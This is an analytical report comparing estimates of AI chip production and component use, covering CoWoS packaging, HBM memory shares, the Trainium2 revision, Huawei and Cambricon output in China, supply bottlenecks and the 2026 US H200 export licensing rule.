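The estimates for Nvidia in 2024 are within 7% of one another, which is good support for Epoch AI's figure if the banks worked from different evidence. The largest gaps are for Google and Amazon, the companies Epoch AI has the least information about.

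The Google rows are not quite comparable because JP Morgan's totals include custom chips that Broadcom makes for other companies. A rough adjustment is to use Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, which Epoch AI estimates at about 88% in 2024 and 92% in 2025. Applying those shares to JP Morgan's totals gives Google about 62,000 wafers in 2024 and 89,000 in 2025. This reduces the gap with Epoch AI from 19% to 9% in 2025, but the gap is still 21% in 2024.

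Broadcom's other customers therefore do not explain the 2024 gap unless their chips used far more packaging than their revenue suggests. A lower margin that year seems less likely than a higher one, because Broadcom's chief executive said in early 2024 that its custom chips could earn margins like the company's overall 75%. A margin of about 52% instead of 60% could explain the gap, since it would raise Epoch AI's TPU count by 21%, but the more plausible causes are the number of packages per wafer, the mix of TPU models or an error in JP Morgan's estimate.

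Epoch AI puts Google's 2025 demand at 81,000 wafers and also cites an estimate of about 80,000 from Global Semi Research. The two differ by only about 1%, but the outside estimates for Google or Broadcom range from 80,000 to 96,000, which is too wide a range to confirm that the method is that accurate.

Estimates of demand may also include orders that customers never needed. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) attributed TSMC's capacity adjustments in early 2025 to earlier overbooking. It put Nvidia at over 60% of CoWoS demand for the year. Epoch AI's estimate is 58.5% of capacity, and the Morgan Stanley note by Chan and colleagues gives 62% of demand. The Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley shares look closer than the wafer counts behind them because Morgan Stanley's figures are higher for both Nvidia and the total.

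For memory, Epoch AI compares its results with TrendForce's estimates of each designer's share of the HBM market by value. The last column gives the differences in dollars, based on Epoch AI's $35.1 billion total for 2025.

| Designer | TrendForce | Epoch AI | TrendForce minus Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 68% | 69% | −$0.4bn |
| AMD | 10% | 7% | $1.1bn |
| Google | 9% | 8% | $0.4bn |
| Amazon | 8% | 6% | $0.7bn |
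| Everyone else | 5% | 10% | −$1.8bn |

TrendForce's estimate of Nvidia's share closely matches Epoch AI's, but its figures are about 43% higher for AMD and 33% higher for Amazon. The differences for Google and Amazon are in the expected direction, because Epoch AI does not count memory held by their manufacturing partners. This omission cannot explain the AMD difference, since Epoch AI does estimate AMD's inventory. If TrendForce is right, the unassigned share of the market is half as large as Epoch AI estimates.

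Company disclosures are usually the best test of a count, because a company knows how many chips it shipped. Analysts can also use them to check production costs. For example, Nvidia's H20 write-down implied a chip count that matched outside reports. But a disclosure can't test a model that already uses it as an input, as Epoch AI's model does with AMD's statement about its 2024 Instinct revenue.

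### Whether the analysts share sources

Several estimates of CoWoS capacity may come from the same few people. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2024, 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, comes from SemiWiki. TrendForce published the same range and credited it to the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, which had cited unnamed supply-chain sources. A post on SemiWiki repeats a Taiwanese press report of a Morgan Stanley capacity estimate. An analyst who treated SemiWiki, TrendForce, MoneyDJ and Morgan Stanley as four independent sources could be counting some of the same information several times.

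Any lack of independence affects estimates of supply more than estimates of use. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's wafers from revenue, prices and package size, while Chan and colleagues at JP Morgan say their figures come from Asian supply-chain checks. The two estimates may still not be fully independent, because a bank analyst also knows Nvidia's revenue and could adjust a wafer allocation until the resulting shipments fit it. JP Morgan's method is not public, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

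Different forecasts can be a sign that analysts worked separately. According to iTiger, JP Morgan forecast that MediaTek, Google's other TPU partner, would receive 18,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. Chan and colleagues had just raised their forecast from 30,000 to 40,000. The banks clearly did not copy this number from each other, although they may have spoken to some of the same suppliers.

Commercial models are difficult to use as a check. SemiAnalysis' model uses evidence from both ends of the supply chain, so a match with Epoch AI's estimates could come from either end. Epoch AI also relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its H100 and GB200 prices and for the timing of Trainium2 deliveries, so a match on quarterly Trainium2 deliveries would be circular.

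### The Trainium2 revision

Amazon's Trainium2 is the clearest case of a disclosure exposing a large error. Epoch AI's January 2026 table listed 2.5 million of these chips, with 500,000 in 2024 and 2 million in 2025. The table gave no interval, only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

The estimate relied on two data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2s and Madison about 320,000 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* also expected a very large deployment, with just under a million Trainium2s in the largest campus alone.

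To get from these sites to all Trainium2s, an analyst has to estimate how many chips were elsewhere:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

In Epoch AI's model of this evidence, the sites hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and Anthropic has 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s, a range Epoch AI calls a rough guess. With 1.03 million chips at the sites, the midpoints give a total of about 1.8 million. Even if the count at the sites is exactly right, the total could be anywhere from 1.35 million, using the highest shares, to 2.5 million, using the lowest. Epoch AI's original estimate therefore matches the total from the most extreme assumptions in its model.

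On 5 February 2026, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed". Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes Amazon as saying "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call, so the figure is a lower bound. Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44% on 23 March, according to its *Changelog*.

Amazon's figure does not show which assumption was wrong. If the two sites had 1.03 million chips, they held 74% of all Trainium2s, compared with 58% at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. If their share was 58%, they had about 810,000 chips.

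The dates suggest that the count at the sites was at least part of the problem. Epoch AI estimated that the sites had 750,000 chips running by mid-2025. In its revised timeline, Amazon had received only 750,000 Trainium2s in total by then, so none could have been in other data centres or awaiting installation. Amazon said that New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 in October, so Madison would have needed at least 250,000 by June. Either the sites had fewer chips in mid-2025 than Epoch AI estimated, or Amazon received more of its chips early.

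Evidence from packaging had pointed to a lower total. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. A SemiAnalysis chart implied that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together these imply about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of about 1.4 million, without using Amazon's disclosure or any data centre evidence. Epoch AI's first estimate for 2025 was 80% above Morgan Stanley's forecast, a gap large enough to justify checking the assumptions before Amazon published anything.

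Epoch AI's original count had about 900,000 too many Trainium2s in 2025, an error the supply ceiling would not have revealed. Epoch AI's current figures imply roughly 25 chips per CoWoS wafer, so the excess chips would have used about 36,000 wafers and $1.1 billion of memory. Both amounts would have fit within the unassigned supply for the year.

The bank forecast production, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 million for 2025 counts deliveries, so the forecast was a little less accurate than it first appears. By the eight-week lag rule, about 1.2 million Trainium2s entered packaging in 2025, which makes the forecast roughly 9% too low. This assumes that Amazon kept receiving more Trainium2s in early 2026. However, Chan and colleagues' supply-chain checks suggest that Trainium2 production ended in 2025, in which case some of the chips Epoch AI projected for early 2026 were probably Trainium3s.

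One success does not show that packaging allocations are generally better evidence than data centres. Morgan Stanley made the forecast before most of the chips existed, so it could have been right partly by luck. Trainium2 was also easier to estimate than Nvidia's chips, because an analyst has to divide Nvidia's wafers among many products. The same forecast included about 180,000 Trainium3s for 2025, but Amazon has not published a figure to check that against. The data centre method was also of some use, since its 90% interval included the right answer.

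Trainium3 could provide another test. Morgan Stanley cut its 2027 forecast from 2.38 million chips to 2 million but still expected 1.7 million in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*). If production were steady and delivery took eight weeks, about 1.4 million of the 2026 chips would arrive by the end of the year. Chips made in 2025 could raise the total to 1.6 million. A disclosed count of 1.5 million would therefore support the 2026 forecast, despite being below 1.7 million, while a count of 2.2 million would contradict it.

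### How to reconcile two estimates

The gap between Epoch AI's 377,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2025 and Morgan Stanley's 425,000 shows how to work through a disagreement.

1. **Use the same unit.** Both figures count CoWoS wafers, so they need no conversion. With chip counts, an analyst would first have to check whether each source counts packages or dies.

2. **Match the dates.** Epoch AI counts a wafer when a chip enters packaging. Morgan Stanley may count it at a different stage, and a difference of one month could account for about 19,000 of the 48,000 wafers.

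3. **Match the scope.** Chan and colleagues include 35,000 wafers at Amkor. Most should stay in the comparison, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's AI chips wherever they are packaged. But 15,000 of them are CoWoS-R, the version that Nvidia uses for its Vera CPU. If they were for CPUs, the comparable figure is 410,000.

4. **Calculate what would close the gap.** The remaining difference is 33,000 wafers, or 9%. Epoch AI's estimate would rise by that much if Nvidia made 9% more chips, or if each wafer yielded 8% fewer working packages.

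5. **Look for separate evidence about each explanation.** Nvidia's own count of Blackwells through October 2025 is 460,000 higher than Epoch AI's. At about 14.4 working packages per wafer, those chips would need 32,000 wafers, almost exactly the remaining gap. Some of them may have used wafers from 2024, so the match is probably closer than it should be.

6. **Test the explanation on another component.** The missing Blackwells would also contain about $1.3 billion of memory, which would raise Nvidia's share of the HBM market from 69% to 73%. TrendForce puts it at 68%. Both figures could be right if Nvidia paid about 7% less per gigabyte than Epoch AI assumes, but Nvidia does not publish what it pays. Undercounted Blackwells are therefore a good explanation for the gap in wafers, but the memory estimates do not confirm it.

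## Estimating Chinese AI chip output, where sales data are thin

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, does not report how many Ascend chips it sells. Epoch AI therefore cannot divide revenue by price, as it does for Nvidia, and takes its Ascend counts from other analysts. The most detailed of those estimates start from components, because analysts can at least try to count the logic dies and memory stacks Huawei obtained. Many of these parts came from abroad despite US export controls, so the people involved had little reason to publish figures.

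Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and four stacks of HBM, and the 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks. Both use four stacks per die, so an analyst can tell which component would run out first without knowing how many of each chip Huawei made.

### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. That would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. It also says that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. This is good evidence that chips with TSMC dies were common, but a few samples cannot show what share of all Ascends they made up.

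The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, gives a lower figure of more than 2 million dies. The Tom's Hardware headline *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* calls them chips, but 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs, since each 910C uses two.

The rest of the logic comes from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC makes the 910C on its N+2 process but does not disclose its AI revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *是时候重估中芯国际了* (2026), so the revenue method used for TSMC does not work here. SMIC reported using 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older types of chips.

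Analysts instead multiply SMIC's advanced capacity by yield and by the share of wafers used for Ascend chips. According to TrendForce, CSIS put 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month and yield at around 20%. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated the 910C's yield at about 30%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

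Epoch AI puts the area of a 910C die at about 665 mm², so roughly 77 fit on a wafer. By CSIS's figures, a year of SMIC's 7 nm output would contain 3.7 million working dies. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, that is enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. With 45,000 wafers a month and a 30% die yield, the total would be 5 million 910Cs.

Even the lower figure is well above any estimate of Huawei's output, so the share of wafers that SMIC allocates to Ascends matters as much as yield. Patel and colleagues think this share is low because small phone chips are a better use of SMIC's wafers. Making 200,000 910Cs would take about 14% of SMIC's wafers using CSIS's figures and 4% using the higher figures.

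The SemiAnalysis article says that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This is probably a mistake, because the same arithmetic gives only about 1.5 million dies from that many wafers, including faulty ones. The figure would be plausible as millions a year.

### Whether logic or memory sets the limit

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had shipped little HBM by September 2025, so Huawei depended on foreign HBM. Estimates usually start from SemiAnalysis' approximate figure of 13 million stacks acquired by China. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.

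The table shows how many 910Cs these components could make in total, assuming a packaging yield of 80%. Changing that yield would move both ceilings by the same proportion.

| Logic dies | HBM stacks | Logic ceiling | Memory ceiling | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9m from TSMC | 13m | 1.16m | 1.30m | Logic |
| 2.9m from TSMC | 10.4m | 1.16m | 1.04m | Memory |
| 2.0m from TSMC | 10.4m | 0.80m | 1.04m | Logic |
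| 2.0m from TSMC, 1.0m from SMIC | 10.4m | 1.20m | 1.04m | Memory |

With CSIS's figure of 2 million TSMC dies, the supply of logic dies limits output unless SMIC adds at least 600,000 working dies. That is about 16% of what SMIC could make in a year on CSIS's figures, so memory fairly easily becomes the limit instead. The table leaves out packaging capacity. Bernstein's report on Chinese AI chips named packaging and foundry capacity, not memory, as the probable bottlenecks in 2025.

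SemiAnalysis disagreed and expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Its counts for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei's finished chips contained about 8 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 10 million, almost all of its assumed share.

Epoch AI, however, subtracts only the memory in chips made in late 2024 and 2025. It estimates that these included 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which would have used 7.6 million stacks. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether chips made earlier in 2024 used memory from the same 13 million stacks.

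### The estimates for 2025

Epoch AI's sales methodology collects the main estimates for 2025. The last column of the table is a calculation of how many logic dies the finished chips would contain.

| Estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | Up to 200,000 | Up to 400,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05m |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46m |
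| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.40m |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both appear to count finished chips, so they probably disagree on the evidence. SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips but 39% higher in dies, because SemiAnalysis assumes many more 910Cs. Bloomberg's reporting is closer to Bernstein's 910C count. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level.

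Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis' count of 910Cs because SemiAnalysis provides a far more detailed analysis, while the other estimates appear only as totals in press reports. Two more totals don't resolve the disagreement. Mizuho also forecast 700,000, including the older 910A, and TrendForce cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 800,000.

The Commerce Department's figure may count only chips that Huawei could make domestically. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports. The quoted sentence does not mention where the parts came from, but a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) describes the department's projection as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture".

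"Indigenously" can hardly mean that every part was Chinese, because China made so little HBM. If it means that the dies came from SMIC, Huawei could have made another 605,000 chips with TSMC dies. Assuming SemiAnalysis' mix of chip models and allowing for packaging losses, those chips would have needed about 1.4 million dies. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough, even after Huawei used some for its 2024 production.

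A difference in scope could therefore explain the gap in finished chips, but the two sources also disagree about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, though many of the dies would have to wait for HBM. That is more than six times the number of dies in 200,000 910Cs. The estimate by Patel and colleagues is uncertain too, because the same article says that unlimited HBM would have raised Huawei's 2025 output to only 1.175 million chips.

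Revenue gives a rough check on estimates of how many chips Huawei sold. *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* (Wu) puts the company's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. Dividing that by 805,000 Ascends gives about $9,300 per chip. Dividing it by 200,000 gives $37,500, which is about Epoch AI's central price for a B200, a much faster chip. The revenue figure comes from unnamed sources and may include servers, but it suggests that 200,000 is too low a count of all Ascends sold.

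### What Cambricon discloses

Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company whose chips SMIC also makes, is listed in Shanghai and publishes unit counts. Its annual report lists 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold in 2025. These totals combine its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, with small, far cheaper edge chips for embedded devices.

Epoch AI separates the two by using revenue. It estimates that Cambricon sold 13,901 edge chips in 2024 for 6.54 million yuan, or about 470 yuan each. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan, so at the same price:

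edge chips sold = 3.39 million ÷ 470 ≈ 7,200

Siyuan 590s sold = 117,436 − 7,200 ≈ 110,200

The weak step in the estimate is the number of edge chips in 2024. Growth rates in the annual report imply that Cambricon made 25,042 units that year and sold 38,943. Epoch AI counts every unit made as a Siyuan 590 and treats the difference of 13,901 as edge chips. But the production figure covers all products, so the difference may instead be chips made earlier and sold from stock.

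The estimated number of edge chips sold has little effect on the 2025 figure for Siyuan 590s, which would be 7% higher if Cambricon had sold no edge chips and 7% lower if it had sold twice as many as Epoch AI estimates. For 2024, separate estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support Epoch AI's count.

Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold in 2025, about a month's production, so a component estimate based only on sales would be about 8% too low. The company may have been rebuilding its stock rather than having trouble selling its chips, since it sold about 2% more units than it made over 2024 and 2025 together.

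Cambricon's prices also provide a check on the Huawei estimates. Dividing Cambricon's revenue by Epoch AI's chip count gives about $8,500 per Siyuan 590 in 2025. Huawei's 910C is about three times as fast on Epoch AI's figures, so $9,300 for an average Ascend seems low. Huawei may have sold fewer than 805,000 chips, or earned more than $7.5 billion.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached this total by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The 950PR and 950DT are new models that use the same logic dies.

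| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but the match is weak support because half of the total is itself a Huawei production target. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei was targeting 750,000 950PRs and would begin full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year.

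Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI looks at two companies that allegedly supplied restricted Samsung memory to China. It treats their revenue above a normal level as payment for that memory, then divides by $15 per gigabyte to estimate how much they supplied. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

Other evidence is consistent with a lower total. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end chips, with more than half of them, or over 1.06 million, coming from Huawei. Wu reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. That would be 1.28 million chips at the 2025 average of about $9,400 per chip, which is based on Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascends. A larger share of cheaper models could explain the gap between this number and the higher total.

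ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei leader, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This comparison is little help in estimating Ascend sales volume, because Nvidia was selling almost nothing there.

SMIC's capacity probably does not limit the 2026 total. Huawei cut the area of each logic die from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. If 30% of the larger dies work and defects are random, about 48% of the smaller ones should work. A wafer would then provide about 66 good dies instead of 23. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s would require about 3,400 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis forecast advanced capacity of 60,000 a month for 2026. The 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, so its yield could be lower than 48%.

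A US rule that took effect on 19 November could increase competition for those wafers. 凤凰网 reports that foundries can no longer clear advanced chips from mainland Chinese designers just by checking the number of transistors, and that TSMC has reportedly suspended affected orders at 16 nm and below. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have network switches and CPUs made at TSMC. If Huawei has to move that work to SMIC, fewer wafers will be left for Ascend chips.

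Chinese HBM is harder to estimate because production was only beginning. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT's HBM production would grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These timing assumptions cut its estimate of Ascend chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

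Even the reduced figure of 240,000 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei had planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so a short delay would push many of these chips into 2027. Without the 950DT, Epoch AI's total would be 1.26 million.

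The 2026 estimates partly support SemiAnalysis' September 2025 forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs is close to that number of chips but requires only 960,000 stacks, because each 950DT needs four stacks instead of the 910C's eight.

SemiAnalysis also predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because of the 950PR, which uses LPDDR instead of HBM. SemiAnalysis had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers. Epoch AI estimates that only 750,000 Ascends will contain HBM, including those that use the old stockpile or smuggled memory.

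Bloomberg's September 2025 report has held up less well. It said that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates 430,000 910Cs but 1.5 million Ascend chips in total, which would contain about 3 million dies, nearly twice the reported maximum.

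## What component shares show about bottlenecks and export policy

Epoch AI found that four chip designers used most of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only a small share of its advanced logic.

| Component | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |
| CoWoS capacity | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

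Nvidia's share of memory rose by 24 percentage points in a year, while the share that Epoch AI cannot assign to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon fell from 34% to 10%. The combined share of AMD, Google and Amazon stayed at about 20%. Epoch AI attributes Nvidia's gain to Blackwell chips, which carry much more memory than the chips they replaced, and to US export controls, which cut China's purchases starting in December 2024.

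An earlier Epoch AI analysis found slightly higher shares, with the four designers using over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM and about 12% of logic. Its shares were higher partly because it used earlier supply windows, which contained less of each component. Its HBM window contained $31.6 billion of HBM, compared with $35.1 billion in the current one, and the 561,000 CoWoS wafers in the current estimate would be 90 to 97% of the capacity in its packaging window. It also assumed that half of all unfinished chips had reached packaging, while the current estimate assumes 70%.

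Epoch AI's launch post gives a CoWoS share of 80 to 85%, which fits the last three quarters of 2025 but not the first, when the share was 99%. Its figure of about 11% for logic in 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain, because the methodology gives lower shares for both years, 7.1% for 2024 and 10% for 2025.

The quarterly figures suggest that the tightest input changed during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83 to 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64% to 85% around the start of 2025 and reached 97% in the last quarter, though an error of a few percent could account for the difference between that and 100%. Epoch AI concludes that the bottleneck was packaging first and memory later.

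### From a share to a bottleneck

A component limits output if having more of it would let designers make more chips. A designer's share of past supply does not directly show whether it would.

HBM has few uses outside AI chips, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it in a glut or a shortage. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by sales, which leaves out idle production lines. If memory makers could have made another $3 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2025 but had no buyers, the designers' share would still have been 97%.

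A rising share also does not prove that memory was getting scarcer for the four US designers. When export controls shut Chinese companies out of the market, the memory they would have bought became available to other buyers. This raised the US designers' share and made memory easier for them to get.

Epoch AI measures CoWoS by capacity, so a low share could mean that some packaging lines were idle, but its estimates fit poorly with what TSMC said at the time. In the third quarter of 2025, when the four designers used an estimated 86% of capacity, TSMC's executives called CoWoS "very tight" and said it was sold out into 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The other 14% may have gone to untracked designers, or been CoWoS-S capacity that Blackwell could not use. Some of it may not have existed yet,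 if TSMC added lines later in the year than Epoch AI's straight-line growth implies. The packaging shortage may well have eased overall but not for Nvidia.

Phone and PC chip companies use most advanced logic wafers, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. If those companies hold firm contracts, an AI designer can run short of wafers while using only a tenth of the supply.

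Epoch AI calls logic a "softer" constraint because AI designers could outbid other customers. The costs support this, since logic for a B300 costs about $1,050, or 2.4% of the chip's estimated price. Nvidia could pay twice as much per wafer with little effect on its profit, while doubling the price of memory would add about 11% of the chip's price to Nvidia's costs. However, Epoch AI's overview page for the dataset describes logic, packaging and memory as "binding physical constraints", a stronger claim than the consumption shares can support.

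The number of suppliers is also a poor guide to scarcity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and HBM 4,174. With Counterpoint's market-share figures for the second quarter of 2026, HBM would score about 3,900 because Samsung had gained on SK Hynix, but memory was no easier to buy.

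Better evidence of a bottleneck comes from what buyers and suppliers do. For HBM, the most persuasive sign is that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Companies rarely finance a supplier's factory if they can buy the product elsewhere. According to IFP, Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only 50 to 66% of customers' demand for memory, although that figure was not limited to HBM.

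Prices are less informative here, because annual contracts kept the average HBM price roughly flat in 2026 while suppliers were sold out. An idle stock of HBM large enough for several months of production would suggest that something other than memory was limiting production. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Nvidia held enough loose HBM in January 2026 for about 330,000 B300s, or three weeks of production at its sales rate in the following quarter.

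### Whether 3 nm logic is the new bottleneck

Epoch AI's 10% figure for AI's share of logic is a poor guide to 2026, because Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. At the midpoint of that range, SemiAnalysis's 60% share would be about 1.2 million wafers a year. That is three times what the four designers used at 3 nm and 5 nm together in 2025, although SemiAnalysis's figure may include CPUs and network chips.

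There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. IFP reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for 3 nm wafers at three times capacity in November 2025, and that some customers were offering double the normal price. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage continued into September 2026 and that Amazon's chip unit gained a larger allocation. 华尔街见闻 reports that in October TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, which will start volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC also brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027.

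The factory is stronger evidence than the threefold figure, which may include orders for more than customers needed, as happened with CoWoS. Wei's descriptions of supply also vary. In June 2026 he called it "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), but six weeks later he said the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to 卜.

The expected 15% price rise would add about $3,000 to a $20,000 wafer. Analysts estimate that each wafer yields 6 to 13 Rubin chips, so the increase would be $230 to $500 per chip, at most 1% of a $50,000 selling price. That is too little to make AI chip designers order less. If demand is far above capacity, TSMC must be rationing wafers by choosing among customers, and the price does not reflect the full shortage.

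All this shows that 3 nm wafers are scarce, but not that they limit AI chip production more than packaging or memory does. Chen reports that CoWoS was also short, and the HBM makers had sold their 2026 output. Data on unfinished stock would help identify which of the three is the limit. A buildup of logic dies without memory would suggest HBM, while a buildup of HBM at Nvidia would suggest logic or packaging. The value of Nvidia's raw materials stock tripled between January and July 2026, but rising memory prices could account for part of that.

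### The H200 export condition

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain AI chips to China. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, while Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

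An applicant must certify, with supporting data, that:

- the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, for use in the United States, for any of the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- the exports will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users;
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be at most half of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

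The rule's introduction applies the 50% cap to shipments of the product, but the regulatory text applies it to total processing performance. The two measures are equivalent for a single chip model but could differ if an application covered several models.

The term "foundry capacity" covers TSMC's logic production and arguably its packaging, but not HBM, because a foundry makes chips designed by other companies. HBM is instead relevant to the ban on delays, since an H200 that uses scarce HBM could delay a US order for a B200.

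Epoch AI lists this policy as one use of its component data, since analysts can compare the inputs used by exported chips with world supply. According to IFP, Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026. They contain about 35 million gigabytes of HBM and took roughly 9,300 CoWoS wafers, each less than 1% of estimated supply for the year. But the rule forbids "any delay", so a small share is not enough to determine whether the exports comply.

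IFP argues that new H200s for China almost certainly displace chips for US customers, because H200s share scarce inputs with newer chips and US customers would have received most of what those inputs could make. TSMC says its 3 nm and 5 nm-family processes share 85 to 90% of their tools, and SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for HBM3E and HBM4 on the same processes. IFP's most direct evidence is a report that Nvidia moved capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026.

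CSIS's *Export Controls* takes the opposite view, arguing that Nvidia has no practical way to switch production between H200s and Rubins because they use different logic processes, packaging and memory. It also objects in principle to the government directing a company's production.

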